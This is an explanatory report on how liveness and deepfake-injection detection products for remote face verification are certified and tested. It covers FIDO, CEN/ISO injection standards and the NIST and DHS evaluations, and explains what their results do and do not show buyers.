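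FIDO sorts attacks into levels A, B and C, mainly by the time, expertise and equipment they need and how hard it is to obtain a likeness of the victim's face. A layman can prepare a Level A attack in less than a day, such as showing the camera a photo from social media. Level B allows up to a week and some skill, and includes paper masks and videos of the victim. Level C takes longer and needs experts or bespoke equipment, and includes silicone masks. The laboratory must try six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B. It doesn't have to try any from Level C, so a FIDO certificate doesn't show that a product can detect the kind of mask iBeta uses at Level 3.

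Generated faces appear at all three levels. A face animated from one photograph with a cheap, readily available tool is Level A. If the tool needs several photographs or a video, the attack is Level B, and if the tool is "more sophisticated", it is Level C. FIDO doesn't define the boundary between B and C precisely, and tools that needed an expert when its editors drew it may not need one now. The editors expect attacks to become easier as knowledge spreads and plan to update the ratings. Some ratings already look generous to vendors. FIDO puts an ordinary video of the victim in Level B because it considers attackers less likely to find a video than a photograph, which seems doubtful for victims who post videos online.

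Fourteen species can also be less varied than they sound, because each model of printer, phone or monitor used to print or display a picture counts as a separate species. The laboratory chooses the species, subject to FIDO's approval, and the requirements do not say that any must use generated video. However, four of the eight Level B species must suit the technology under test. This is a strength, because a laboratory that knows which signal a product relies on can choose fakes that might imitate it.

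The vendor receives the recipes, procedures and materials well before the test. FIDO wants laboratories to use roughly equivalent fakes, and sharing recipes probably also prevents disputes about whether a fake was valid. But the vendor can use the recipes to prepare, so a pass is good evidence that the product stops those fakes and weaker evidence that it stops fakes its developers have never seen.

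### Requirements from NIST and ETSI

Services that follow NIST's final guidelines of July 2025 must meet the 7% limit on accepted impersonation attacks. The earlier draft allowed 15%, according to comments the liveness vendor FaceTec sent to NIST. A FIDO component certificate at BioLevel 1 also allows 15%, so it can't show that a product meets the final limit. BioLevel 2 and both face verification levels allow at most 10 accepted attacks out of 150 per species, or 6.7%, which is just within the limit.

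These percentages are policy choices, and FIDO has changed its own too. A 2018 draft would have allowed a product to accept nearly half of the attacks from the attack species it detected worst. FIDO adopted the 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later.

Temoshok and colleagues require controls and testing for injection attacks but set no limit on missed forgeries. NIST's separate fraud rules require services to check every remote communication channel for warning signs such as blocklisted proxies and IP addresses. These checks may expose an attacker even if the video is flawless.

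Vendors sometimes overstate NIST's injection rules, which require a defence but not a particular detection rate. iProov (2025), which sells liveness detection, writes that NIST now requires services to detect a compromised or replaced data stream, and that very few products can do this. Without a required rate, much will depend on the auditors. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the NIST guidelines, has published new assessment criteria that include injection attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

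In Europe, ETSI TS 119 461 covers identity proofing for trust services, such as issuing digital certificates in the Spanish case. Version 2.1.1 applies to applicants who appear in person, talk to an employee over video or complete an unattended remote check. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, it covers more than presentation attacks and requires both injection testing and documented evidence. A service that relies on a provider covered by the standard should ask for this evidence, because knowing that a product was tested doesn't tell the service how many injected videos it missed.

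FIDO requires less for face verification. The vendor documents its protections against injection and the laboratory checks the documentation. Neither has to attempt an injection attack, although FIDO may add penetration testing in a later version. This is easy to miss in the FIDO Alliance's announcement of the programme, which promises at least 10,000 tests and describes IAPAR as a measure of resistance to "spoof and deepfake attacks". Under the current requirements, 2,100 of the tests are attacks, and any deepfakes among them are played on a screen in front of the camera.

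### What a certificate supports

iBeta ran the Identy test on a Samsung Galaxy S20 with Android 12 and an iPhone 15 with iOS 17.2.1, between 13 and 28 July 2026. Those operating systems date from 2021 and 2023. The letter is direct evidence about one application on two phones. Extending it to a newer phone takes some faith, and extending it to a web browser with a cheap laptop camera takes much more.

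FIDO Alliance (2024) issued a certificate for iProov's Dynamic Liveness in July 2024. The certificate lists an IAPAR of 0.00%, a false reject rate of 0.14% and the name of the laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics, but not the software version or the attack species. Even with no misses in 150 attacks per species, the true miss rate could be 2% or more. The laboratory completed its evaluation in June 2024, and the certificate expires in January 2028. As of December 2026 it is still valid, although the test is almost two and a half years old and any generated videos in it would predate the current tools.

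The public list on FIDO Alliance's website gives more detail about versions. Its entry for Northern Point Technology's identity verification product includes a version number for each component, such as "Deepfake Detection (DFD) v3", which a buyer can compare with the software on offer. But the list gives only one IAPAR per product, and this appears to be the average across species. One product that TÜV Informationstechnik tested has an IAPAR of 1.76%. A single species with 150 attacks can't produce that figure, because two accepted attacks would be 1.33% and three would be 2%. Thirty-seven accepted attacks out of 2,100, the total for 14 species, would round to it. Those 37 could be spread almost evenly across all 14 species, or ten could fall in each of three species and seven in a fourth. A product with the second pattern would be much easier to attack, but its public figure would be the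 same.

FIDO partly addresses these problems. Each vendor must file a document describing the configurations the certificate covers, so a buyer can check whether its own setup is among them. For software-only products in remote use, only the laboratory controls the test copy, and the vendor may not keep the test images, so it cannot train on them. FIDO also reviews the requirements periodically, and added deepfake videos to them in August 2023. Certificates expire, so vendors must eventually consider a new test. These measures help little if a new kind of fake appears a month after the laboratory has finished.

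Specialists disagree about how much work presentation attack detection still needs. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved*, Allgrove of Ingenium calls it "fairly mature at this point and effective these days" and names injection as the industry's main fear for 2026. Schuckers concludes from years of research competitions that detection is improving but "still not a solved problem". They may be judging different products, since laboratories mostly test products whose vendors expect them to pass, while competitions also attract experimental systems. The low error rates on FIDO certificates fit Allgrove's view, but they can't settle the disagreement because the tests used fakes the vendors knew about in advance.

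The best evidence about a certified product is often the test report behind the certificate. FIDO requires the report to include the IAPAR of the most successful species, the number and description of the fakes, and the testers' experience. The laboratory may give the report only to the vendor and FIDO, but the vendor may share it, and a buyer can require that in the contract.

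## Laboratory tests for injected video

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only fakes that an attacker shows to a camera, so a vendor who wants evidence about injected video needs a different test. CEN, the European standards body, published the first formal specification for such a test, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, CEN approved it for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years, or about now, whether to make it a full European Standard.

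An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, will build on CEN's text. Injection involves both biometrics and computer security, so ISO formed a joint group from its committees on the two fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. In June 2026, the project page for ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed a working draft at stage 20.60, meaning the comment period had closed. The project had reached that stage on 6 June 2025. ISO plans to publish the standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), and the requirements may change before then.

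ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (April 2025) is the first working draft of the standard. Its clauses on evaluation, rating and reporting have nearly the same headings as CEN's, and Carta edited both documents. The draft is therefore a good guide to how laboratories test now, though its details may differ from CEN's text and from the final standard.

### Delivery methods and injected content

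The draft divides an injection attack into two parts. The delivery method (the "injection attack method") is how the attacker replaces the camera's data. The content (the "injection attack instrument") is what the system receives instead, such as a face-swapped video of the victim. Content is grouped into species, as fakes are in a presentation test. Each combination of a delivery method and a species is an attack type.

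Defences likewise check either the data path or the content. The draft classes random challenges, which are hard for attackers to prepare for, as content checks. Liveness software designed to detect screens and masks can also count as a content check if the product runs it on injected video too. The draft recommends combining several defences because each addresses only particular attacks.

As image generators improve, the faces they produce become harder for a content check to catch, but the added realism doesn't help an attacker get past a check on the data path. A buyer who wants to know whether a product is keeping up with generative AI therefore needs to know how its content check performed, but a certificate usually gives one verdict for all the defences together.

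The draft leaves out cryptographic protections such as secure elements, which are chips that protect secret keys. It therefore excludes signing by the camera, which might be the most direct proof of a video's source. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics think camera signing is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras are unprotected.

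### What the laboratory has to try

The evaluation starts from a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and the functions that should stop them. The vendor may write it or help the laboratory write it. A vendor could be tempted to leave out threats its product handles badly, so ISO/IEC requires the laboratory to check that the document covers all existing threats. No laboratory can fully check this, but it can object to obvious gaps.

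At the two upper levels, the laboratory must also use content and delivery methods that the security target doesn't list, which is a more practical safeguard. FIDO, by contrast, gives vendors the recipes for its attacks well before the test. A pass under the injection rules should therefore be somewhat better evidence of how a product handles attacks its vendor didn't prepare for.

| Level in the draft | Content species | Delivery methods | Effort | Attacks the product must resist |
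|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Level 1) | none | none | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | rated up to Basic |
| Substantial (Level 2) | at least 10 | at least 2 | 25 person-days | rated up to Substantial |
| High (Level 3) | at least 15 | at least 3 | at least 30 person-days | rated up to High |

At the Basic level, the vendor declares that the product meets a set of technical requirements, or a laboratory spends two or three days confirming that it does. Nobody attacks the product in either case, so a Basic certificate is no evidence that the product has ever stopped an injected video.

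The person-days for the upper levels include writing the security target, making the content and drafting the report, so only part of the time goes to the attacks. Fifteen species and three delivery methods make 45 possible combinations, but the draft requires at least 10 attack types. The laboratory could therefore meet the minimum without pairing its most convincing content with the delivery method most likely to work.

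Carta, who directs the French laboratory CLR Labs, argues that laboratories need a common test plan because each would otherwise invent its own. The draft makes the amount of work more uniform, but the laboratory still selects the attacks, and two laboratories that meet the minimum may differ a lot in skill.

### A pass rule without an attack error rate

To pass, a product must resist every attack rated at or below the level of the certificate. An attack that gets through counts as a vulnerability, and the vulnerability counts as exploitable if the laboratory can reproduce the attack at least once. Two successes with one attack type are therefore enough to fail the product, even if it stopped every other attack. The laboratory doesn't have to calculate an APCER or any other attack error rate.

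Failing a product for any reproducible attack is a sensible rule for injection, because an attacker who has found a working attack can automate it. The rule is much stricter than FIDO's, which lets a product accept 10 of 150 attacks from one species. If injected videos succeeded at that rate and the service did not limit attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce about 67 successes. The stricter rule also prevents a laboratory from diluting one serious weakness with hundreds of easily detected attacks, and it leaves more time for improving attacks because the laboratory doesn't have to repeat each one 150 times.

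But a laboratory that makes only a few attempts can easily miss an attack that works occasionally. If an attack succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, a laboratory that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries it 100 times is almost certain to get in. The draft's comment that testing reproducibility "does not require a very large number" of injections is true only of reliable attacks.

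Without a rate, a buyer also can't tell whether a product passed easily or barely. A product could pass in 2025 and again in 2027 while its content check became much worse at catching generated faces, and neither certificate would show the decline.

Some vendors publish attack figures anyway. Oz Forensics reported an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 0% for its web, Android and iOS software after tests at the laboratory BixeLab, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. FaceTec gives the number of attacks, which is more useful. Its product rejected all 48 injection attacks that BixeLab tried across Android, iOS and the web. Even if the 48 attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 6%. If BixeLab divided them equally among the three platforms, the limit for any one platform would be about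 17%. These calculations treat the attacks as a random sample, which they weren't, so they illustrate the uncertainty of small tests better than they estimate the success rate.

The draft does require a rate for genuine users. The laboratory must run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the resulting BPCER must correspond to the figure in the security target. This stops a vendor from passing with a product that rejects almost everybody. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, which is lenient. A service with 100,000 genuine applicants could wrongly flag 15,000 of them and stay within that limit.

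As in presentation tests, 300 transactions give only a rough estimate of a low rate. iProov (2026) reports a BPCER of 1.3% from its injection test at Ingenium. If Ingenium ran only the minimum 300 transactions, it recorded four rejections, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.4%. The draft also sets no minimum number of people and requires no breakdown by age, sex or skin tone.

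When the laboratory tests the full system, including the face match, it reports a false non-match rate instead of BPCER. The draft's formula for that rate counts only genuine users whom the system classifies as injection attacks. It omits genuine users who fail the face match, presumably by mistake.

### How an attack's rating can fall

Only attacks rated at or below the certificate's level count, so the rating of a successful attack can decide the result. ISO/IEC adapted the rating method from smartcard evaluations. The laboratory scores the attack on seven criteria, once for discovery (devising the attack and showing that it works) and once for exploitation (repeating it under real conditions). More demanding attacks get higher totals. A total of 0 to 9 gets no rating, while 10 to 19 is rated Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High.

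An attack might at first take an expert more than 25 working days to devise and less than a day to repeat. It might also require specialised equipment, information that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and several recordings of the victim. A few years later, with better public tools, someone with moderate skill could devise the same attack in under three days and repeat it in under an hour, using pictures from the victim's social media.

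| Criterion | Discovery, at first | Exploitation, at first | Discovery, later | Exploitation, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face or voice | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human scrutiny during the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
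| Total | 25 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

The first rating is 25 + 19 = 44, which is High. A product that the laboratory defeated with this attack could still get a Substantial certificate, because the draft treats an attack rated High as residual risk at that level. The later rating is 10 + 10 = 20, or Enhanced basic, because the same attack now takes less effort, and the unchanged product would fail.

The draft includes a note that an attack's level can change over time, but its evaluation clauses don't require anyone to rate old attacks again. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, writes that certification covers a particular version and configuration and doesn't establish that a product is secure today. For a Substantial certificate, the laboratory may already have a working attack on file. The vendor can keep the evaluation report private, so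 a buyer should ask for its summary of vulnerabilities and find out whether any residual attack has become easier.

A High certificate is less exposed to falling ratings, since an attack with 44 points would have failed the product. Its main weakness is that the laboratory may have missed an attack. The longest band on the draft's time scale begins at 25 working days, while an entire High evaluation may take only 30 person-days. Experienced testers can reuse tools from earlier work but will probably still miss many of the attacks that take longest to develop.

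Adding the points for discovery and exploitation also understates the danger of attacks that people can share. In the first rating above, 25 of the 44 points are for discovery, which somebody has to do only once. Anyone who obtains the finished attack faces only the exploitation effort, worth 19 points. The sum is a reasonable measure of how hard the attack is for the first attacker, but most victims will probably face later attackers.

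An attack's rating also gains points if the laboratory had non-public information or switched off the limit on attempts. This is fair as long as real attackers would struggle to get the same advantages. If they could learn as much by trial and error, the extra points would make the attack look harder than it is, and might lift its rating above the certificate's level.

Finally, a single mark of "not practical" removes an attack from consideration at every level. One reason for this mark is human scrutiny so thorough that an attacker wouldn't dare to try. The draft's example includes an operator who asks the applicant to move a hand in front of the face. But the man arrested in Murcia is accused of 38 attempts at live video checks, so laboratories should be cautious about assuming that an operator's presence deters attackers.

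### Passing without showing the product a generated face

The laboratory first checks whether it can deliver any content, starting with the simplest. If it can't get a delivery method to work in the time available, the draft says that making the rest of the content is "not necessary". This clause effectively waives the requirement in the table of levels to assess 10 or 15 content species. A product can therefore reach the High level without its content check receiving a deepfake.

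In one published evaluation, Ingenium spent 40 days testing iProov's Dynamic Liveness at Ingenium's own Level 4, which provides for at least three delivery methods and 15 types of content. iProov reports that Ingenium couldn't establish any delivery method and so never delivered the synthetic faces and deepfake videos. To its credit, iProov explains this clearly. Its *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* summarises the result more briefly as "blocking all injection attack attempts". That is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the product recognised deepfakes, and the test provides no evidence of whether it can.

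Laboratories have a good case for the rule. In a sponsored Biometric Update article about its new testing service, iBeta says it doesn't matter which defence stops the attack. A bank wants to keep the impostor out, and a deepfake that is never delivered does it no harm. Making convincing content takes days that the laboratory could use to test more delivery methods. Also, a vendor that blocks the data path completely shouldn't get a worse result than one that lets injected video in and then catches it.

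Another argument for blocking the path is that a generated video's realism doesn't matter if an attacker can't deliver it. A product with a strong path defence could stay secure through several generations of face-swap programs, while a content check would need constant retraining. iProov presents its result in roughly these terms, as preventing injection instead of detecting it afterwards.

The case is weaker when the certificate has to remain useful for years. Ingenium's testers couldn't deliver anything in 40 days with the methods they tried. If somebody later finds a method that works, the content check becomes the remaining defence against a generated face, and the evaluation didn't measure how well that check works. iProov warns that "defending against one without the other leaves organizations exposed". A buyer can't confirm from this test that the product has both defences.

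Tests that play fakes on a screen in front of a camera can only partly substitute for tests of injected video. iProov's 2024 FIDO certificate shows that its product resisted fakes presented to a camera, possibly including generated videos, but any such video would have carried traces of the screen.

A laboratory could test the content check separately, on a copy of the product with its path defences switched off. The draft's rating tables already cover tests in which a critical countermeasure has been deactivated for the evaluators, and add as many as eight points to the attack's score. The result need not affect whether the product passes, but buyers could use it to see what happens if the path defences fail. It is also the part of the evidence most likely to go out of date as generators improve.

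### Comparing published certificates

Demand for these certificates is growing, partly because of regulation. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that ETSI's rules give EU trust service providers until the end of 2026 to complete testing that covers injection. In September, *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider* (Burt, 2026) counted eight companies that had passed an independent injection assessment.

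Unissey, a French liveness company, received the first certificate from CLR Labs in December 2024. It moved up to Substantial in June 2025 and later to High, for software that runs in a web browser. Unissey's product chief told Biometric Update (*Unissey upgrades biometric IAD certification from CLR Labs to High Level*) that a web application has limited access to the device's sensors and system data, which makes it harder to verify where a video came from. Content checks may therefore matter more in a browser than in a phone app.

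Unissey says the certificate confirms that its product is effective on all devices, browsers and operating systems. No laboratory could test all those combinations in a few weeks, and Unissey's product chief calls the web ecosystem "extremely fragmented". The announcement is good evidence that CLR Labs found no practical attack on the configurations it tested. Biometric Update's article doesn't give the number of attacks or the share that reached the content check.

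Burt (2026) reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that WebCapture, software from the French identity company Idemia, blocked every attack in a BixeLab assessment in October 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced the result as independent validation against deepfakes and biometric fraud. "Blocked" could mean that the laboratory failed to deliver the deepfakes, or that it delivered them and the software recognised them as fake. Only the second would be evidence that the software can detect a generated face.

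A certificate may also cover only some of a vendor's products. Persona (2026) announced a High certificate for its Android software in November. A bank that also accepts applications from iPhones or laptops would need separate evidence for those devices.

The level numbers are even less comparable than in presentation testing. Level 2 is Substantial in the ISO/IEC draft, but Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that Ingenium's Level 2 corresponds to CEN's High. The British certifier ACCS, whose test plan is also aligned with CEN/TS 18099, bases its levels on the kind of attack. In its *Injection Attack Detection (IAD) testing certification*, Level 1 involves replayed video and deepfakes first appear at Level 2. iProov describes Ingenium's Level 4 as exceeding CEN's High in scope and rigour. Level 4 requires the same minimum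 numbers of delivery methods and content types as High in the ISO/IEC draft, so the extra assurance has to come from the longer test and more complex attacks.

A laboratory may be accredited for other kinds of test but not for injection testing. BixeLab is unusually clear about this in a 2025 letter on FaceTec's product. It explains that NVLAP, the US accreditation programme for laboratories, doesn't currently accredit injection testing to CEN/TS 18099, so BixeLab worked "in close alignment" with the specification and the outcome isn't NVLAP-accredited. The letter also lists the software versions and operating systems, which makes it more useful to a buyer than a level number alone.

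Buyers also have no trusted ranking of injection detectors to consult, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*. The ISO/IEC group is discussing a minimum list of delivery methods that every laboratory would recognise, which would make passes easier to compare. Comparing content checks would also require laboratories to deliver the same generated faces to every product and publish how many each product missed.

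## Government tests of commercial products

Vendors pay for the laboratory tests behind their certificates and rarely publicise a failure. Two US agencies, NIST in 2023 and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2024 and 2025, tested many vendors' liveness software against the same kinds of attack and published the bad results along with the good. Their figures are the best public evidence of how much liveness products differ. They are weaker evidence about generative AI, because neither agency has identified any of the attacks in those three tests as a deepfake.

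### NIST's 2023 evaluation

For two months in early 2023, NIST let developers anywhere submit up to two passive algorithms each for free. Forty-five developers sent 82 prototypes. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 21,000 genuine pictures and 20,000 attacks, all stored on NIST's computers. They tested every algorithm on detecting impersonation, and 27 on detecting evasion as well. The impersonation test used about 9,400 of the attack pictures.

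NIST used nine types of attack, all publicly documented, but didn't tell developers which ones it had picked. After the test, Ngan and colleagues named only the types that several developers detected well, and the rest are still identified only by number. The disclosed impersonation attacks are flexible silicone masks and photographs, either printed or shown on a tablet. The table gives the share of attacks an algorithm missed when its threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine pictures.

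| Impersonation attack | Pictures | Best APCER | Tenth-best APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, printed or on a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

For each undisclosed attack type, the tenth-best of the 82 algorithms missed around half of the attacks. The best algorithm also varied by attack type. ID R&D's stronger entry missed none of the ordinary photographs and 0.5% of the zoomed ones, so it would have looked nearly perfect if NIST had tested only photographs. But it missed 42% of Type 4 attacks and 42% of Type 7 attacks. CyberLink's stronger entry was the best on Types 4 and 7 but wasn't among the ten best on photographs.

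Ngan and colleagues added together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The sum beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, because the algorithms made partly different mistakes. A service that tried this would have to pay for four products. It would also have to choose them in advance, whereas Ngan and colleagues probably chose theirs after seeing the results.

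In the ordinary photo attacks, the edge of the paper or tablet was usually visible, along with the hands holding it. Error rates rose for every algorithm when zooming in removed these clues, which suggests that some of the software was relying on them. Idemia's better entry went from 0% to 2.8%, and one from Alice Biometrics went from 0% to at least 6%. A test set full of visible edges and fingers therefore makes software look better at examining faces than it is.

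Ngan and colleagues give the zeros in the table an uncertainty of plus or minus zero, which understates the true uncertainty. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the attack scores, and resampling a set with no misses always gives zero misses, even if the set is small. By the Rule of 3, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.2% for the photographs and 1.4% for the silicone masks. It could be higher still if many of the 207 mask pictures show the same few masks.

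Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation, even on the same pictures. For Type 4, the lowest APCER was 62% in the evasion test and 13% in the impersonation test.

A small change in threshold could also greatly change how many attacks an algorithm missed, so results at a single threshold can make a usable algorithm look unusable. In the evasion test, CyberLink's algorithm missed 52% of Type 7 attacks when it flagged 1% of genuine pictures, but only 1% of the attacks when it flagged 3.5% of genuine pictures.

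NIST also tested algorithms on videos, but too few for firm conclusions. The impersonation test used 79 attack videos, ten of them with silicone masks. Several algorithms did better on a video than on a still from the same session. With APCER held at 1%, one from Kasikorn Labs flagged 19% of genuine stills as attacks, but 2% of genuine videos. Kakao Brain's algorithm did worse on video, missing 4% of attacks instead of 1%, but with 79 videos the difference is about two attacks.

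False alarm rates varied by race and sex, and the pattern differed between algorithms. No group fared consistently worse, which is mildly reassuring about the technology in general, but a particular product could still have a much higher false alarm rate for one group. The analysis didn't cover age.

The evaluation excluded injection attacks, active checks and special hardware. Its pictures show a cooperative person with a neutral expression, roughly in the centre of a fixed camera's view, so they are closer to passport photographs than to selfies taken at arm's length in dim light.

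### The 2024 DHS demonstration

DHS tested products in a setting closer to a bank customer's. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) had three tracks, for authenticating identity documents, matching selfies to them, and detecting presentation attacks. In the third track, testers ran passive systems on stored samples and active systems on new, live captures, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

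Facephi, a Spanish vendor that took part, describes three classes of attack. Class A used pictures, either printed or shown on a screen. Class B added paper masks and on-screen videos, and Class C required specialised hardware and a lot of money.

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. DHS concluded that either approach can provide strong security. But one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, the easiest class, where the median was 2%. Error rates for both catching attackers and letting genuine users through also varied considerably between smartphones. A result on one phone is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform for a service whose customers use dozens of models.

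The four systems that stopped every attack may have done so by flagging more genuine users. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* gives the company's own system a BPCER of 0.3% and an APCER of 3.3%. Paravision says this was nearly 2.5 times better overall than the runner-up. If it added or averaged the two rates to get that figure, the four systems must each have flagged close to 9% of genuine users, or more.

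That is hard to reconcile with the result of ID R&D, which had one of the two passive systems with perfect attack scores. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the system met the usability threshold on multiple devices. Perhaps most of its false alarms came from other phones, or Paravision combined the rates differently. Either way, a buyer should ask for both error rates on each phone before paying extra for a perfect attack score.

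### The 2025 rally

DHS followed the demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which again had separate phases for face matching, documents and liveness. DHS announced the liveness phase on 31 July 2025. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* lists high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks among the methods of impersonation.

Paravision (2026) gives the fullest description of the test design. The Maryland Test Facility, which runs these tests for DHS, evaluated 18 systems with 645 volunteers and phones including the iPhone 14, Samsung Galaxy S22 and Google Pixel 7. Class A attacks were printouts and screen replays, Class B included masks and cut-out photographs, and Class C used specialised or expensive methods.

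DHS set a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many systems reached them.

| Result | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the BPCER threshold | 2 | 8, of which 3 also met the goal |
| Met the APCER threshold | 3, of which 1 also met the goal | 1 |
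| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

The BPCER threshold was 5%. Biometric Update doesn't give the APCER threshold, but it must lie between 3.3%, the rate of a system that passed, and about 14%, the rate of the second-best passive system, which failed. The 14% figure is based on Paravision's account that the failed system's rate was eight times Paravision's own 1.7%.

Most of the passive systems rarely flagged genuine users but were poor at stopping attackers. This may partly reflect the vendors' choice of settings rather than a weakness of passive technology. A system that flags 0.5% of genuine users could be made much stricter and stay within a 5% limit, and NIST's results for CyberLink show how much a stricter setting can improve detection. RIVR published only one pair of error rates per system, so its figures can't be used to distinguish a weak detector from a lenient setting.

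The APCER figures also leave out the face match, so a product that missed the RIVR threshold might still meet NIST's 7% limit for the whole system. But each quoted APCER is a single figure for a test with three classes of attack. If these figures are averages, an overall rate of 1.7% could include a much higher rate in Class C.

Three systems stood out, and their vendors have all identified themselves.

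| System | BPCER | APCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive, P9) | about 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active, A5) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io (active, A2) | 6% | 0% | the fastest active system |

Identy.io met every goal except the one for BPCER, and there it also missed the threshold, by one percentage point. If each system was tested once on each of the 645 volunteers, Idemia passed with about 31 false alarms and Identy.io failed with about 39. Chance could easily account for the difference between passing and failing here. Of the other active systems, A6 had the worst result in every category.

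Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* reports that the company's liveness product made no errors of either kind in iBeta's Level 2 test. In RIVR, the product let through about one attack in 60, and it was the best passive system there. The two tests may have used different versions, but a buyer can't assume that a product with no errors in one laboratory's test will have none when another tester uses different fakes.

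Allgrove of Ingenium calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature," which describes Paravision, Idemia and Identy.io well enough but not the typical passive entrant.

### Older users and active checks

Active checks appear harder for older people. Paravision reports that active systems had higher error rates for older users in the 2024 demonstration, while passive systems performed consistently across demographic groups. In its 2026 account of RIVR, Paravision reports that DHS again found higher error rates among older users on some active systems.

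Paravision sells passive liveness detection, so it has a reason to repeat this finding. The finding is still plausible, because older people may need longer to follow instructions, and active checks in RIVTD took up to 40 seconds. A pension provider should probably give the finding more weight than a difference of one or two points in APCER, and test its chosen product with older customers before launch.

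NIST's finding that no group fared consistently worse doesn't contradict this. It came from passive software, and it concerned race and sex.

### Stored pictures and live users

NIST ran all its tests offline, on pictures it already had. Ngan and colleagues give good reasons for this. Every algorithm receives the same pictures, so differences in error rates come from the software rather than from how steadily a tester held a photograph. The test can also be repeated and easily enlarged, whereas presenting 20,000 attacks by hand to each of 82 products would be impractical.

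Offline tests use stored pictures, so they leave out other parts of a liveness check. A real product may guide the user into better light, reject a blurred picture or ask for another attempt. Without these steps, a product could look worse or better in testing than it would in service. Offline tests also don't let an attacker adapt, for example by adjusting a mask after the first attempt fails.

Active checks can't be tested on stored pictures, because somebody has to respond to the challenge. DHS therefore used both stored samples and live users in the same programme. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a press release, says the passive test processed samples acquired earlier, while the active test covered the complete capture process with real users.

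The split undermines the most popular comparison in the RIVR results. Paravision claims that its passive system beat the best active one, Idemia's, on both security and user experience. Paravision's software analysed pictures that somebody else had captured, whereas volunteers had to complete Idemia's whole procedure. Some of Idemia's false alarms may have come from people misunderstanding an instruction, which can't happen when a passive system runs on stored pictures. The times aren't comparable either, because Paravision's 2.3 seconds is how long its software ran, while Idemia's 23 seconds is how long its users took.

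A fair comparison would test both kinds of product with the same volunteers on the same phones and time each check from opening the camera to the decision. Passive checks would probably still be faster, but perhaps not ten times faster.

### Anonymous vendors and undisclosed attacks

NIST named the developers but did not disclose most of the attacks that defeated their products. DHS has described the attacks by class and identified each vendor only by an alias, such as P9.

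Anonymity probably attracts more vendors. The one whose system missed 88% of screens and printouts might not have taken part under its own name, and the public would then have no evidence that such a product exists. But anonymity also means a bank could be using that product today without knowing how it performed.

Vendors can reveal their aliases, and the ones with good news tend to do so. Their announcements are accurate in places where a hurried reader will still be misled:

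- IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had met "100% of all performance thresholds". This doesn't mean that it stopped 100% of attacks, since it missed 3.3%.
- Incode reported the second-lowest APCER among passive systems. If Paravision's comparison is right, that was about 14%, and it failed the DHS threshold.
- Paravision claims stronger attack detection than the best active system, by which it means Idemia's. Identy.io's active system missed no attacks.

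Some press coverage is confusing. The full headline of Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* also mentions five vendors meeting all goals, but those five were in the face-matching track, which had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. No liveness system met all its goals. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* calls Paravision the only liveness provider to meet the BPCER goal, but Paravision counts three systems that did. The other two may belong to vendors that hadn't publicly identified themselves.

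Paravision advises buyers to ask vendors whether they entered RIVR, and under which alias or aliases. Asking for every alias is important because a vendor with several entries could reveal only the best. If a vendor says nothing, the buyer can't tell without asking whether it did badly or never entered.

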